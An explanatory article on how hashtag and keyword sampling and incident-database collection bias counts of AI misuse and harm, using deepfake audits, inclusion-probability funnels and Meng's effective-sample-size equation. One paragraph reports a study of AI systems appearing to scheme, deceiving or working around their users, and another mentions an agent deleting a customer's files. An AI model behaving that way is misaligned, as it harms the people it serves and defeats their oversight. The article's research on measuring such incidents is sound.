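# Hashtag and keyword sampling in AI incident databases: how selection bias distorts estimates of misuse and harm

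## How a harmful event becomes a number

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. Several organisations keep public databases of these events. Volunteers submit most of the material in the AI Incident Database (AIID), mainly news articles, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. Other researchers search social media directly for hashtags and keywords such as "deepfake".

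Selection bias usually makes the resulting totals a poor measure of how much harm AI does, though readers often treat them as one. Some kinds of event are far more likely than others to enter the collection. The databases also define "incident" differently. Suppose a bank clerk stops a victim from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. This near miss is an incident under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* by Atherton and McGregor (2026), but it would be a hazard under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

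### One faked video, step by step

In an invented example, a week before a regional election, someone uses a video generator to make a twenty-second clip of a minister announcing a hospital closure, which she never did. The forger posts the clip on a short-video platform under the caption "She finally admits it", some voters believe it, and the minister's party complains to the election authority. This is one incident, but a researcher wants to know how many faked videos of politicians circulate in the country that month. All of those videos, on every platform, form the target population, meaning everything the estimate should describe.

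An AI-generated clip that fools everyone goes uncounted, unless a researcher's search happens to find the clip itself. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), people who watched short silent clips of a single person speaking in public recognised only 52.6% of the AI-generated ones and took about a quarter of the real ones for fakes. Detection also depends on how the fake was made. In the experiment in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), viewers spotted 79% of the videos that a generator had animated from a still image, but 43% of those it had made from a text prompt. These viewers had been asked to judge authenticity, and people scrolling through a feed presumably do worse. A platform label would help them, but *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, found one on only 33% of the deepfakes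 (realistic fakes that pass for authentic) that it identified in politically sensitive contexts.

Someone who notices an incident then has to describe it publicly, and each post or article about it counts as a report. People who ignore the incident, or only warn their family in a private chat, add no report. Some victims never report what happened to them themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents, notes that every incident reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than directly from the child. Delay also reduces the number of reports, because a clip can disappear before anyone documents it. On X, volunteers can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, found that the first note on an AI-generated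 video arrived after a median of 11.3 hours.

The post must also contain the words the researcher searches for. These may be AI keywords, which name the technology ("aigenerated", "deepfake"), or topic keywords, which name a subject ("election", "flood") and do not mention AI. The forger's caption contains neither. A post exposing the clip is more likely to contain one, but it may not. Chrysidis and colleagues collected over 150,000 posts with misleading images or videos, together with their notes. About 11% of the notes and under 1% of the posts mentioned AI. Most of that material was authentic footage with a false caption, but even for the AI-generated videos, only about 53% of the notes mentioned AI or named a model. The true share may be lower, because the team relied partly on AI words in the notes to decide which videos were AI-generated.

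The part of the target population that the researcher's search can reach is called the sampling frame, a term that *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) carried over from survey research to social media. A hashtag frame contains only posts with a particular tag. *Think before you collect* (Mayr and Weller, 2016) points out that it leaves out people unfamiliar with hashtags, people who tag in another language, and replies in which users drop the tag. A keyword frame is wider because it includes any post whose searchable text contains the word. A single-platform frame covers only one site, so it excludes a copy of the minister's clip on a messaging app, whatever the search term. Many studies combine these limits by searching one hashtag on one platform. When the frame misses part of the target population, the resulting error is called coverage error, and a bigger sample from the same frame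 does not reduce it.

Researchers often improvise their choice of keywords, a practice that *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (2024) criticizes, and this choice strongly affects the sample. Rijsbosch and colleagues used fifteen topic keywords and five AI keywords, and took 150 posts for each keyword on each platform. A quarter of their posts therefore came from searches for AI keywords, regardless of how common such posts are on the platforms. They also mixed search methods, switching from keywords to hashtags when the results ran out and relying mainly on hashtags on TikTok. The platforms' recommendation systems ranked the results, so popular posts were more likely to appear.

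The search returns everything that matches, including the minister's genuine speeches. A classifier, which may be a person or a program, then decides which posts show the harm. Precision is the share of accepted posts that are true cases. Recall is the share of all true cases that the search or classifier finds. Sen and colleagues observe that researchers can filter out irrelevant posts later, but must collect again to recover missed ones. Classification is hard even for specialists. Working in pairs, Rijsbosch and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to 0.69 on their main labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They counted a video as generated or manipulated only when they saw clear signs of it. This rule favors precision over recall, and would probably miss a very good fake of the minister.

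By this point the researcher may have forty posts about one clip. Deduplication merges the reports that describe the same incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,114 reports of deepfakes in the AIID but 296 incidents. Mistakes in deduplication can outweigh every other error in the count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. Counts can also be too low, because a single AIID entry may cover thousands of harmful conversations.

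Finally, someone publishes the count, and the caveats tend to be omitted. Abraham and colleagues recount how an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### What the losses add up to

The chance that a given event enters the sample is its inclusion probability, π. It is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance applies only to the cases that survived the step before:

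π = p(noticed) × p(posted about) × p(right words) × p(returned) × p(accepted)

The invented figures below follow 1,000 faked videos of national leaders and 1,000 of town councillors.

| Step | Leaders: share that passes | Leaders: videos left | Councillors: share that passes | Councillors: videos left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 90% | 900 | 30% | 300 |
| Someone posts about it | 90% | 810 | 20% | 60 |
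| The post has the right words | 70% | 567 | 30% | 18 |
| The search returns it | 80% | 454 | 50% | 9 |
| The classifier accepts it | 80% | 363 | 80% | 7 |

The inclusion probability is about 36% for a leader and 0.7% for a councillor. Forgers targeted both groups equally, but a reader of the database would conclude that they rarely target local politicians. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel with six filters and argue that the biases multiply from one filter to the next. Their example of an event with a high inclusion probability is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral. Their low-probability example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, where no journalist reports it.

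Errors can also push the count up. If N is the true number of events, d the average number of entries per incident that remain after deduplication, and P the precision of the final list, then:

published count = N × π × d ÷ P

Suppose the search finds 100 real incidents, so that N × π = 100. If each produces an average of 1.2 entries and 80% of the published entries are genuine, the database contains 100 × 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 150 entries.

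### When the system itself fails

The minister's clip is a case of misuse, because a person used an AI tool to do harm and the tool worked as designed. In other incidents the system itself fails, as when an AI agent deletes a customer's files or a drafting tool produces a fake precedent that a lawyer then cites in court. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse and failure as overlapping ways of looking at an incident, and the AIID records both.

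For counting, the two cases differ in who posts about them and why. The forger knows that AI made the clip but has good reason to keep quiet, so reports come from the minister's staff, fact-checkers and political rivals, who must first find out that it is fake. A user whose files have vanished often knows which product did it and has a motive to name it, either to complain or to warn others. Some users also post out of curiosity. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, examined 125 posts about what AI tools can and cannot do. In 36.8% of them, users documented limitations they had discovered. In another group of 26 posts, users tested what the tools could do, and in 19 of these they did so out of curiosity.

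A search for AI keywords therefore probably finds failures more readily than fakes, while news-based databases may do the opposite. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered 698 distinct incidents in five months from material that users had shared online. In these incidents, AI systems appeared to scheme, which roughly means deceiving or working around the people they serve. The study reports that conventional databases such as the AIID systematically under-represent such cases. Social media also misses incidents, because some employees are forbidden to post about the company's software and some users never notice the error. A total that adds misuse to failure combines incidents that had different chances of being counted, and a change in the mix may only reflect who chose to post.

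### Existence, trend and prevalence

People use incident databases to claim that something happens, that it is becoming more common, or that it occurs at a particular rate. The first claim is the easiest to establish. If the record is correct, one well-documented fake of a minister proves that people make such fakes, however many others the search missed. An empty database does not prove that something never happens. Abraham and colleagues label a harm with no records "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against reading the label as evidence of absence.

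Incident counts can show a trend in harm only if the probability that an event is included stays constant or changes in a way the researcher can measure. Suppose a television documentary raises the share of noticed councillor fakes that people post about from 20% to 40%. The count rises from 7 to 14, although forgers have made no more videos than before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 proposal for AI insurance, describes how public attention inflates AIID counts, while reduced coverage lowers them as AI becomes routine. It treats under-reporting as the stronger effect, but bases this more on suspicion than measurement.

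Driverless cars allow a direct test because companies testing them in California must report every collision to the state. Abraham and colleagues compared those filings with the AIID's monthly count of driverless-car incidents and found a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that the two counts rose and fell in exact proportion. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. Some divergence is unsurprising because the state's filings include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, but a correlation this weak makes the AIID count a poor guide to the trend in collisions.

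A trend claim also needs a denominator, the total number of cases whether harmful or not, if it is about the rate of harm ("AI is becoming more dangerous each time someone uses it") rather than the count ("Forgers made more fakes this year than last"). Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a system that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The number rose 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought such support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates are rough, since they extend OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but they show how the number of harmful cases can rise while the rate falls.

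Prevalence is the share of a stated population that shows the harm, so it needs a denominator. The harmful cases must come from that population, with inclusion probabilities that the researcher knows or can estimate. Dividing the 150 database entries by the number of posts on TikTok would produce a percentage, but not the prevalence of harm in any defined population. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, states that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts define the population, the exposure, the harmful event and the period before counting anything. For the minister's case, analysts might ask how many of the videos of politicians that users upload to one platform each month are fakes.

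### The same hundred incidents per post, per view and per user

Even when a search finds every incident, researchers still have to choose which unit to count. For example, a platform might carry 1 million posts from 200,000 accounts in a week, and 2 million users might view those posts 100 million times. The search finds all 100 incidents, each a single faked video. Ten accounts uploaded the videos, which drew 1 million views from 300,000 users.

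| Unit | Calculation | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 of 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Views | 1,000,000 of 100,000,000 | 1% |
| Accounts that posted a fake | 10 of 200,000 | 0.005% |
| Users who saw a fake | 300,000 of 2,000,000 | 15% |

All four percentages are correct, and the highest is 3,000 times the lowest. A moderator deciding how many uploads to check needs the share of posts that are fake, while someone worried about voters needs the share of users who saw a fake. A "per user" figure is ambiguous unless the writer says whether it counts users who posted a fake or users who saw one.

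Fakes in this example make up a larger share of views than of posts because they attract a hundred times the average audience. Fakes can draw large audiences in practice too. Among the X posts that Chrysidis and colleagues studied, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common in the most viral 1% as in the whole set, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in sensitive contexts had a median of 160,000 views, though their method favoured popular posts.

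Accounts are an awkward unit to count. *On two existing approaches to statistical analysis of social media data* (2019) notes that researchers can observe posts and accounts directly, but that an account need not belong to a person. The length of the period also matters. OpenAI published the figure that Mengesha and colleagues used, which is that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share over a whole year could be much higher, since different people may be in crisis in different weeks. Converting the weekly figure into a share of conversations would require knowing how many conversations each user has.

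## What a hashtag leaves out and what it over-represents

A forger who wants voters to believe a clip will not tag it "deepfake". A hobbyist showing off a new video generator may well do so, and so may a journalist writing about fakes. Harmful and harmless posts therefore carry the tag at different rates, and two numbers are enough to describe the effect. Let a be the share of harmful posts that carry the tag, and b the share of harmless posts that carry it. If a platform has N posts and a share p of them is harmful, a search for the tag returns N × p × a harmful posts and N × (1 − p) × b harmless ones. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the odds of harm in the sample, meaning the number of harmful posts for each harmless one:

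odds in the sample = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (a ÷ b) = true odds × a/b

The number of harmful posts in the sample depends on a alone:

harmful posts found = true number × a

Both formulas assume that the search returns every tagged post and that the classifier makes no mistakes.

Suppose a platform carries 1 million posts in a month, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful, and a hashtag appears on 20% of the harmful posts and 0.5% of the harmless ones. A search for the hashtag returns 2,000 harmful posts and 4,950 harmless ones, so 29% of the sample is harmful. The odds that a post is harmful are 40 times higher in the sample than on the platform. Using 29% as the platform's prevalence would overstate it by a factor of 29, and using 2,000 as the total number of harmful posts would understate it by a factor of five.

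A hashtag can also make harmful posts look rarer than they are. If newsrooms and parties add an official election hashtag to 10% of ordinary political posts, and forgers add it to only 2% of their fakes, the odds that a sampled post is fake are a fifth of the odds among all political posts. If ordinary and harmful posts carry the tag at the same rate, the estimated prevalence is correct, but the count still misses every harmful post without the tag.

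Nothing inside the sample reveals which of these situations the researcher is in. The 29% from the example fits very different platforms:

| How many times as common the tag is on harmful posts (a/b) | True prevalence if 29% of the sample is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 40 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

Knowing the ratio would be enough to work out the prevalence, but not the number of harmful posts. Tagging rates of 80% and 2% have the same ratio as rates of 2% and 0.05%, but on this platform the search would find 8,000 harmful posts with the first pair and 200 with the second.

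### Deepfakes under AI keywords and topic keywords

To estimate a and b, a researcher needs posts that the tag did not select. Rijsbosch and colleagues come close in their audit of AI labels. They searched each platform with both AI keywords and topic keywords, so the two kinds of search can be compared.

The team collected the posts at the end of August 2026 from fresh accounts. The AI keywords were "ai", "genai", "madewithai", "aigenerated" and "deepfake", and the fifteen topic keywords included "war", "storm", "migrants" and "trump". After removing duplicates, posts with several images or videos, and anything uploaded before late August 2023, they had 10,722 posts. They examined a random subsample of 500 by hand, with 100 posts from topic keywords and 25 from AI keywords for each platform.

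Three of the researchers then coded the 500 posts. To count as a deepfake, a post had to show a realistic likeness of something that exists or plausibly could, and look authentic to a viewer with limited digital skills who watched it once at normal speed. The coders judged 177 posts to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of these to be deepfakes. About a third of the remainder were digital graphics such as infographics and illustrations, and most of the others were too stylised or fantastical to pass as real.

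Deepfakes made up 32 of the 100 AI-keyword posts (32%) and 43 of the 400 topic-keyword posts (11%), an odds ratio of about 3.9 (95% interval roughly 2.3 to 6.6, treating each group as a simple random sample). Someone who searched only for AI keywords would have reported about three times the prevalence reported by someone who searched for topics. Pooling the groups gives 15%, but that figure depends on the team's decision to take one post in five from AI keywords. Reweighting the groups would not make either of them a random sample of a platform.

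The odds ratio of 3.9 is the a/b of the AI keywords divided by the a/b of the topic keywords, so it isn't quite the a/b of the AI keywords alone. If makers of deepfakes are drawn to subjects like war and Trump, deepfakes will be more common under the topic keywords than on the platform as a whole, and the true a/b for AI keywords would be above 3.9.

Among the 43 deepfakes that turned up under topic keywords, Rijsbosch and colleagues found only one whose creator had put an AI keyword in the caption. Searching those captions for AI keywords would therefore have had a recall of about 2%, though with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 12%. AI keywords roughly tripled the apparent prevalence in this audit, but a count based on them would probably have missed more than nine deepfakes in ten.

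The recall figure applies only to deepfakes that a topic search brings up. It leaves out fakes with "madewithai" in the caption and no topic word, so recall over all deepfakes could be higher. A platform's search may also match words outside the caption. Recall could also be lower, because the coders' caution probably led them to miss some of the most convincing fakes, whose makers have the least reason to add an AI keyword.

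Platform labels allow a second comparison, this time across all 10,722 posts. Either the creator or the platform can add these labels to mark a post as made or altered by AI.

| Platform | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Topic-keyword posts with an AI label | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 12 |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 8 |
| X | 18% | 1% | 22 |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | 9 |

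The odds ratios here are calculated from rounded percentages, so they are imprecise, especially for X, where the true ratio could be anywhere from about 14 to 45. But the direction is the same on all four platforms. A researcher who used labels to measure AI content would conclude from one search that three quarters of Instagram's short videos involve AI, and from another in the same weeks that fewer than a fifth do.

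Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as platform-wide rates. The platforms' recommendation systems ranked the results, which is one source of bias. If deepfakes attract more engagement than other posts, ranking alone raises their share of the sample, even when creators tag both at the same rate. The team collected most of the AI-keyword posts last so that those searches would not influence what the platforms recommended for other keywords. They accept that their searches may still have affected the share of labelled posts, but not whether a particular post met the definition of a deepfake.

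The coding adds further uncertainty. The researchers excluded 14 posts as unclear, and five posts that they had coded as unclear or as showing no signs of generation carried a platform's AI label, so they regard their totals as a lower bound. The odds ratio of 3.9 would be too high if the fakes they missed are mainly among the topic-keyword posts, where creators rarely mention AI. The sample also contains only posts that were still online in August. When the team checked again two to four weeks later, four of the deepfakes were gone.

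### AI words in posts and in the notes beneath them

A very different collection leads to a similar estimate of recall. Chrysidis and colleagues collected posts with Community Notes on X. Under 1% of the posts mentioned AI, compared with about 11% of the notes. They counted 16.3% of 66,135 image entries and 12.8% of 86,131 video entries as AI-generated, or about 21,800 entries in total.

One per cent of the collection is about 1,520 entries, so even if every post that mentioned AI was AI-generated, a search for AI words would have found at most 7% of the 21,800 AI-generated entries. The true recall is probably below 7%, since some posts presumably mention AI but show authentic footage.

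Searching the notes would have worked much better. An AI reference appeared in 61% of the notes on AI-generated images and in about 2.6% of the notes on other misleading images, so a/b is around 24. By the odds formula, about 82% of the images found through such a search would be AI-generated, compared with 16% of the whole collection. The search would still miss four in ten AI-generated images, and perhaps more, since AI words in the notes influenced the team's classification. Recall also depends heavily on which text the researcher searches, because the same words find most of the AI-generated images in the volunteers' notes but very few in the posts themselves.

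The collection does not represent all AI content on X, because posts that mislead few people, such as a video captioned "I made this with AI", seldom receive a note. The figure of under 1% therefore describes posts that had misled someone, or that a volunteer feared would. These are the posts that matter to a researcher counting misuse, and the ones a search for an AI keyword is least likely to find.

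### Why tagged samples look well disclosed

People who add an AI tag to their own work either want others to know how they made it or don't mind if they find out. Forgers do mind, but honest creators also have a reason to leave the tag off. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, in which people viewed Instagram profiles whose labels disclosed different amounts of AI involvement. Participants were less willing to like or share posts with an AI label, especially emotional ones, according to Sørensen's Copenhagen Business School article, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. Invented footage of a war or a flood is also emotional, so people may be most tempted to leave AI unmentioned in some of the most harmful posts.

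The odds formula applies to disclosure as well as to harm. Suppose a platform has 1,000 AI-generated videos, of which 300 carry a platform label and 700 do not. Creators add an AI hashtag to 40% of the labelled videos and 2% of the others. A hashtag search returns 120 labelled videos and 14 unlabelled ones, so 90% of the sample is labelled, compared with 30% of all the AI videos. A regulator who relied on the sample would think the labelling rules were working well.

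The audit is consistent with this, although its numbers are small. Across both keyword groups, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 58% of the posts made with AI or 3D software carried a platform label or a visible mark such as a watermark. Among posts found through topic keywords alone, the share was between 20% and 50%, depending on the platform. The team offers three possible reasons. Creators who mention AI in a caption may also be more willing to apply the label. They may be less likely to remove the hidden metadata that many generators embed in files and that platforms use to detect AI content. Or the keyword itself may prompt the platform to add a label. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but any of them would make disclosure look more common among tagged posts than among the rest.

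This also helps explain why the odds ratios for labels (8 to 22) are so much higher than the one for deepfakes (3.9). Searches for AI keywords return posts whose creators are open about using AI, and many of those posts, such as cartoons and fantasy scenes, deceive nobody. Plenty of AI content has no such tag. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the organisation AI Forensics, found AI content in about one in four top TikTok results for ordinary hashtags.

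People add AI tags for reasons other than disclosure. A fact-checker may add "deepfake" as a warning, a politician may add it to dismiss a genuine recording, and someone else may use it when reviewing a new app. The audit did not count captions as disclosures, partly because many of them discuss AI without showing any AI-generated content. In a harm count, the genuine recording and the app review are harmless posts with the tag, so they raise b and lower the share of harm in the sample. The fact-checker's post is harder to classify. It may be the only searchable trace of a fake whose own caption never mentioned AI, but a researcher who counts it as a deepfake has counted a report about the harm as the harm itself.

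### Selecting on the dependent variable

Researchers knew about this problem long before video generators existed. Tufekci (2014) argued in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data* that every hashtag study selects on the dependent variable, which means that a case enters the sample because of the thing the researcher wants to explain or measure. For example, someone who studies only revolutions that took place can identify conditions they had in common, but cannot tell how often the same conditions existed in countries where no revolution happened.

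Much of Tufekci's evidence came from protest movements on Twitter (now X). In samples taken on three occasions, roughly 99% of tweets tagged #jan25 supported the Egyptian revolution and 1% were neutral. Under #Bahrain, about 80% supported the uprising there, 15% strongly opposed it and 5% were neutral. Because using #jan25 was close to declaring loyalty, while people used #Bahrain to argue, a researcher who asked whether angry messages or graphic images spread quickly could get a different answer from each hashtag.

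Self-selection can reverse a finding. Tufekci gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, where studies of women who had chosen the treatment suggested that it improved their health. Healthier women had been more likely to choose it, and later randomised trials found that it did harm. Similarly, if tagged deepfakes turned out to spread more slowly than other videos, the cause might be the kind of person who tags them.

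Tagging habits can also change during a study. In the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey, use of the twenty main hashtags rose sharply on 30 May and had fallen by 3 June, though neither the protests nor the conversation had died down. Protesters explained in interviews that once everyone knew the subject, a hashtag only used up scarce characters. People saved hashtags to draw attention to something new or to compete with opponents over Twitter's list of trending topics.

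In the formula, a, the share of posts with the tag, fell while the true number of posts rose. If posts about a protest double from 100,000 to 200,000 while the share with the tag drops from 60% to 6%, a hashtag count falls from 60,000 to 12,000. The same could happen with AI-generated video. Once it is ordinary, people may stop tagging it, and counts of #aigenerated would fall while the number of videos grew.

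Tufekci saw some value in hashtag data, which can show in detail how a particular group talks about a particular event, but advised following the user rather than the hashtag, for instance by using the tag to find people and then collecting everything they post. In *What are we missing?*, D'heer, Vandersmissen and colleagues took a related approach to the 2014 Belgian elections. They started with tweets under #vk2014 and added replies without the hashtag, to compare replies with and without it. Both methods recover what people say after they drop a tag, but they help much less with AI misuse, because they miss a forger who has never used an AI tag or joined a conversation under one.

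*From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of twenty editions of a leading conference on social media research, still lists sampling and representation among the recurring questions. It adds that researchers need to specify whose behaviour they are observing, however large the dataset is.

### Why a million posts can be worth four hundred

It is natural to hope that sheer volume will make up for a lopsided sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how far it does. The result is an equation for the gap between a sample average and the true average. For the prevalence of harm, it is:

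error = ρ × σ × √[(1 − f) ÷ f]

Here f is the share of all posts that are in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much posts differ from one another, and for a yes-or-no property like harm it equals √[p(1 − p)]. The correlation ρ, taken across all posts, is between being in the sample and being harmful. It is zero when harmful and harmless posts enter the sample at the same rate, and positive when harmful posts enter at a higher rate.

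To derive the equation, let R be 1 for a post in the sample and 0 for any other post, and let G be 1 for a harmful post and 0 for a harmless one. The harmful share of the sample is the average of R × G divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the true prevalence leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √[f(1 − f)]. Dividing by f gives the equation. The derivation does not depend on how the posts reached the researcher, so if every post is coded correctly, the equation is exact for a random sample, a hashtag search or a set of complaints.

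The equation is another way of writing the bias that a and b create, because for a yes-or-no property:

ρ = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) ÷ f(1 − f)]

In the example at the start of the section, the tag appeared on 20% of harmful posts and 0.5% of harmless ones, and the sample covered about 0.7% of the platform's posts. This gives a correlation of 0.23. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of 0.0995 and the final factor of about 12 gives 0.28, which is the 28-point gap between the sample's 29% and the true 1%.

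Meng then asked how large a simple random sample would have to be to have the same expected squared error. The answer, the effective sample size, is approximately:

effective sample size = [f ÷ (1 − f)] ÷ ρ²

A sample of 1 million posts from a platform with 100 million has an f of 1%. If the correlation is just 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.0101 ÷ 0.000025, or about 400. If half of all posts had the property, the estimate would be wrong by 2.5 percentage points, but a researcher who treated the million posts as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.1 points. Collecting more posts would not fix this if the correlation stayed the same. As long as the sample remained a small part of the platform, the error and the reported margin would shrink at about the same rate, so the true value would stay far outside the margin even as the researcher grew more confident. Meng calls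 this the Big Data Paradox.

Whether a correlation of 0.005 is negligible depends on how rare the harm is. In each row of the next table, the sample is 1% of the platform and the correlation is 0.005.

| True prevalence | Estimate from the sample | How many times as likely harmful posts are to enter (a/b) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 6 |

For a harm found in one post in a hundred, a tag only has to be one and a half times as common on harmful posts to produce a correlation of 0.005. That is not an extreme assumption, because the AI keywords in the audit had an odds ratio of 3.9 compared with the topic keywords. Worse cases are easy to construct. In the opening example, the 6,950 tagged posts are a less accurate guide to prevalence than one random post. Their estimate is wrong by 28 percentage points, whereas guessing that no posts were harmful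 would be wrong by one.

The error in a hashtag sample also depends on the size of the platform. A random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, because the correlation between being sampled and the quantity being measured shrinks as the population grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Nothing guarantees that this correlation shrinks in a hashtag sample. If it stays at 0.005, the error on a platform with 100 million posts is about 50 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, and about 158 times on a platform with a billion.

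Election surveys provide the best evidence that such small correlations seriously distort estimates. Meng compared a large online survey with the official results of the 2016 American presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election and found that the effective sample size was over 99% smaller than the actual one in the biggest states. This was despite the pollsters' attempt to match their respondents to the population, which nobody does for the users of a hashtag.

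*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the traditional "effective sample size", which some software reports, reflects only the precision lost when some cases receive more weight than others and does not account for remaining selection bias. A hashtag sample with equal weights would therefore show no loss, however strongly inclusion in the sample correlated with the outcome being measured.

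Meng's calculation is about averages, so it isn't a reason to avoid using tags to find examples. In the audit, AI keywords found three times as many deepfakes per hundred posts as topic keywords did. Researchers who need deepfakes to study can therefore find them with less searching, as long as deepfakes whose makers mention AI suit their purpose.

Estimating prevalence from a hashtag sample is difficult because ρ cannot be calculated from the sample alone, where every post has R equal to 1. Meng could calculate ρ because election officials had counted the votes. Nobody publishes an official count of deepfakes, so ρ stays unknown until someone examines posts chosen without regard to the hashtag.

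## How the choice of keywords and platform moves an estimate

Researchers can measure how much an estimate depends on their choice of search terms, even without an independent sample for comparison. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, did this for false and misleading posts. Their method applies to any sample that starts from a keyword list, including samples of AI misuse.

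### Resampling the keyword list

The data came from a European project that measures misinformation on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. In March and April 2025 the team searched for about 100 keywords per language, covering the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral ("migrants", "Zelensky"), and the rest were ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of false claims ("climate scam"), according to the project's second report, Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026).

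The researchers drew 500 posts for each platform in each country and weighted the draw by views, so a video with 1 million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then sorted the posts. The main prevalence figure is the number of misleading posts divided by the number of misleading, credible and unverifiable posts, which leaves out irrelevant and abusive ones. On TikTok, misleading posts made up 20.1% by this definition, but 11.2% of all posts in the cleaned sample.

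An ordinary confidence interval shows how much the result would vary if the team drew another sample of posts from the same collection. It takes the keywords as given. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a two-level bootstrap, which varies the keywords as well:

1. Take the list of K keywords that returned posts.
2. Draw K keywords from the list at random with replacement, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all.
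3. Pool the posts that belong to these keywords, counting a keyword's posts twice if it came up twice.
4. Draw a random sample of posts from the pool, again with replacement, and calculate the prevalence.
5. Do step 4 500 times, then return to step 2, until there are 500 sets of keywords.

This gives 250,000 estimates, and the middle 95% of them form the new interval.

A small invented example shows why the new interval can be so much wider. Suppose four keywords return 50 posts each:

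| Keyword | Posts | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| migrants | 50 | 2 |
| Zelensky | 50 | 3 |
| vaccine side effects | 50 | 10 |
| remigration | 50 | 25 |

Of the 200 posts, 40 are misleading, a prevalence of 20% with an ordinary interval of 15% to 26%. Redrawing the four keywords with replacement can change this estimate considerably. A draw with "migrants" twice, "Zelensky" and "vaccine side effects" would have 17 misleading posts in 200, or 8.5%. If "remigration" appeared twice instead of "migrants", the prevalence would be 31.5%. Both results fall well outside the ordinary interval because posts under the same keyword resemble each other and enter or leave the sample together.

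The real data behaved in a similar way:

| Sample | Estimate | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval with keywords resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 17.5% | 15.9–19.3% | 13.9–21.2% |
| Slovak | 7.6% | 6.5–8.8% | 4.5–16.7% |
| Polish | 6.0% | 5.0–7.2% | 3.4–8.3% |
| Spanish | 5.0% | 4.0–6.2% | 3.4–7.3% |
| TikTok | 20.1% | 17.9–22.6% | 12.6–25.5% |
| Facebook | 11.9% | 10.2–13.9% | 10.1–13.8% |
| X | 8.7% | 7.3–10.4% | 5.9–14.0% |
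| YouTube | 6.8% | 5.4–8.4% | 4.4–9.5% |
| Instagram | 6.7% | 5.4–8.2% | 5.4–8.1% |
| LinkedIn | 1.3% | 0.7–2.2% | 0.6–2.0% |

The Slovak interval became more than five times as wide, and the TikTok interval nearly three times as wide. For TikTok posts in French, the interval widened from 37.5–48.9% to 23.0–52.9%. The team also simulated the mistakes of the junior fact-checkers, who had labelled most of the posts alone. Correcting for these mistakes moved some estimates, such as the French one, which rose from 17.5% to 19.7%, but it widened the intervals only a little. The choice of keywords added more uncertainty than labelling mistakes did, although researchers more often report how well their coders agreed.

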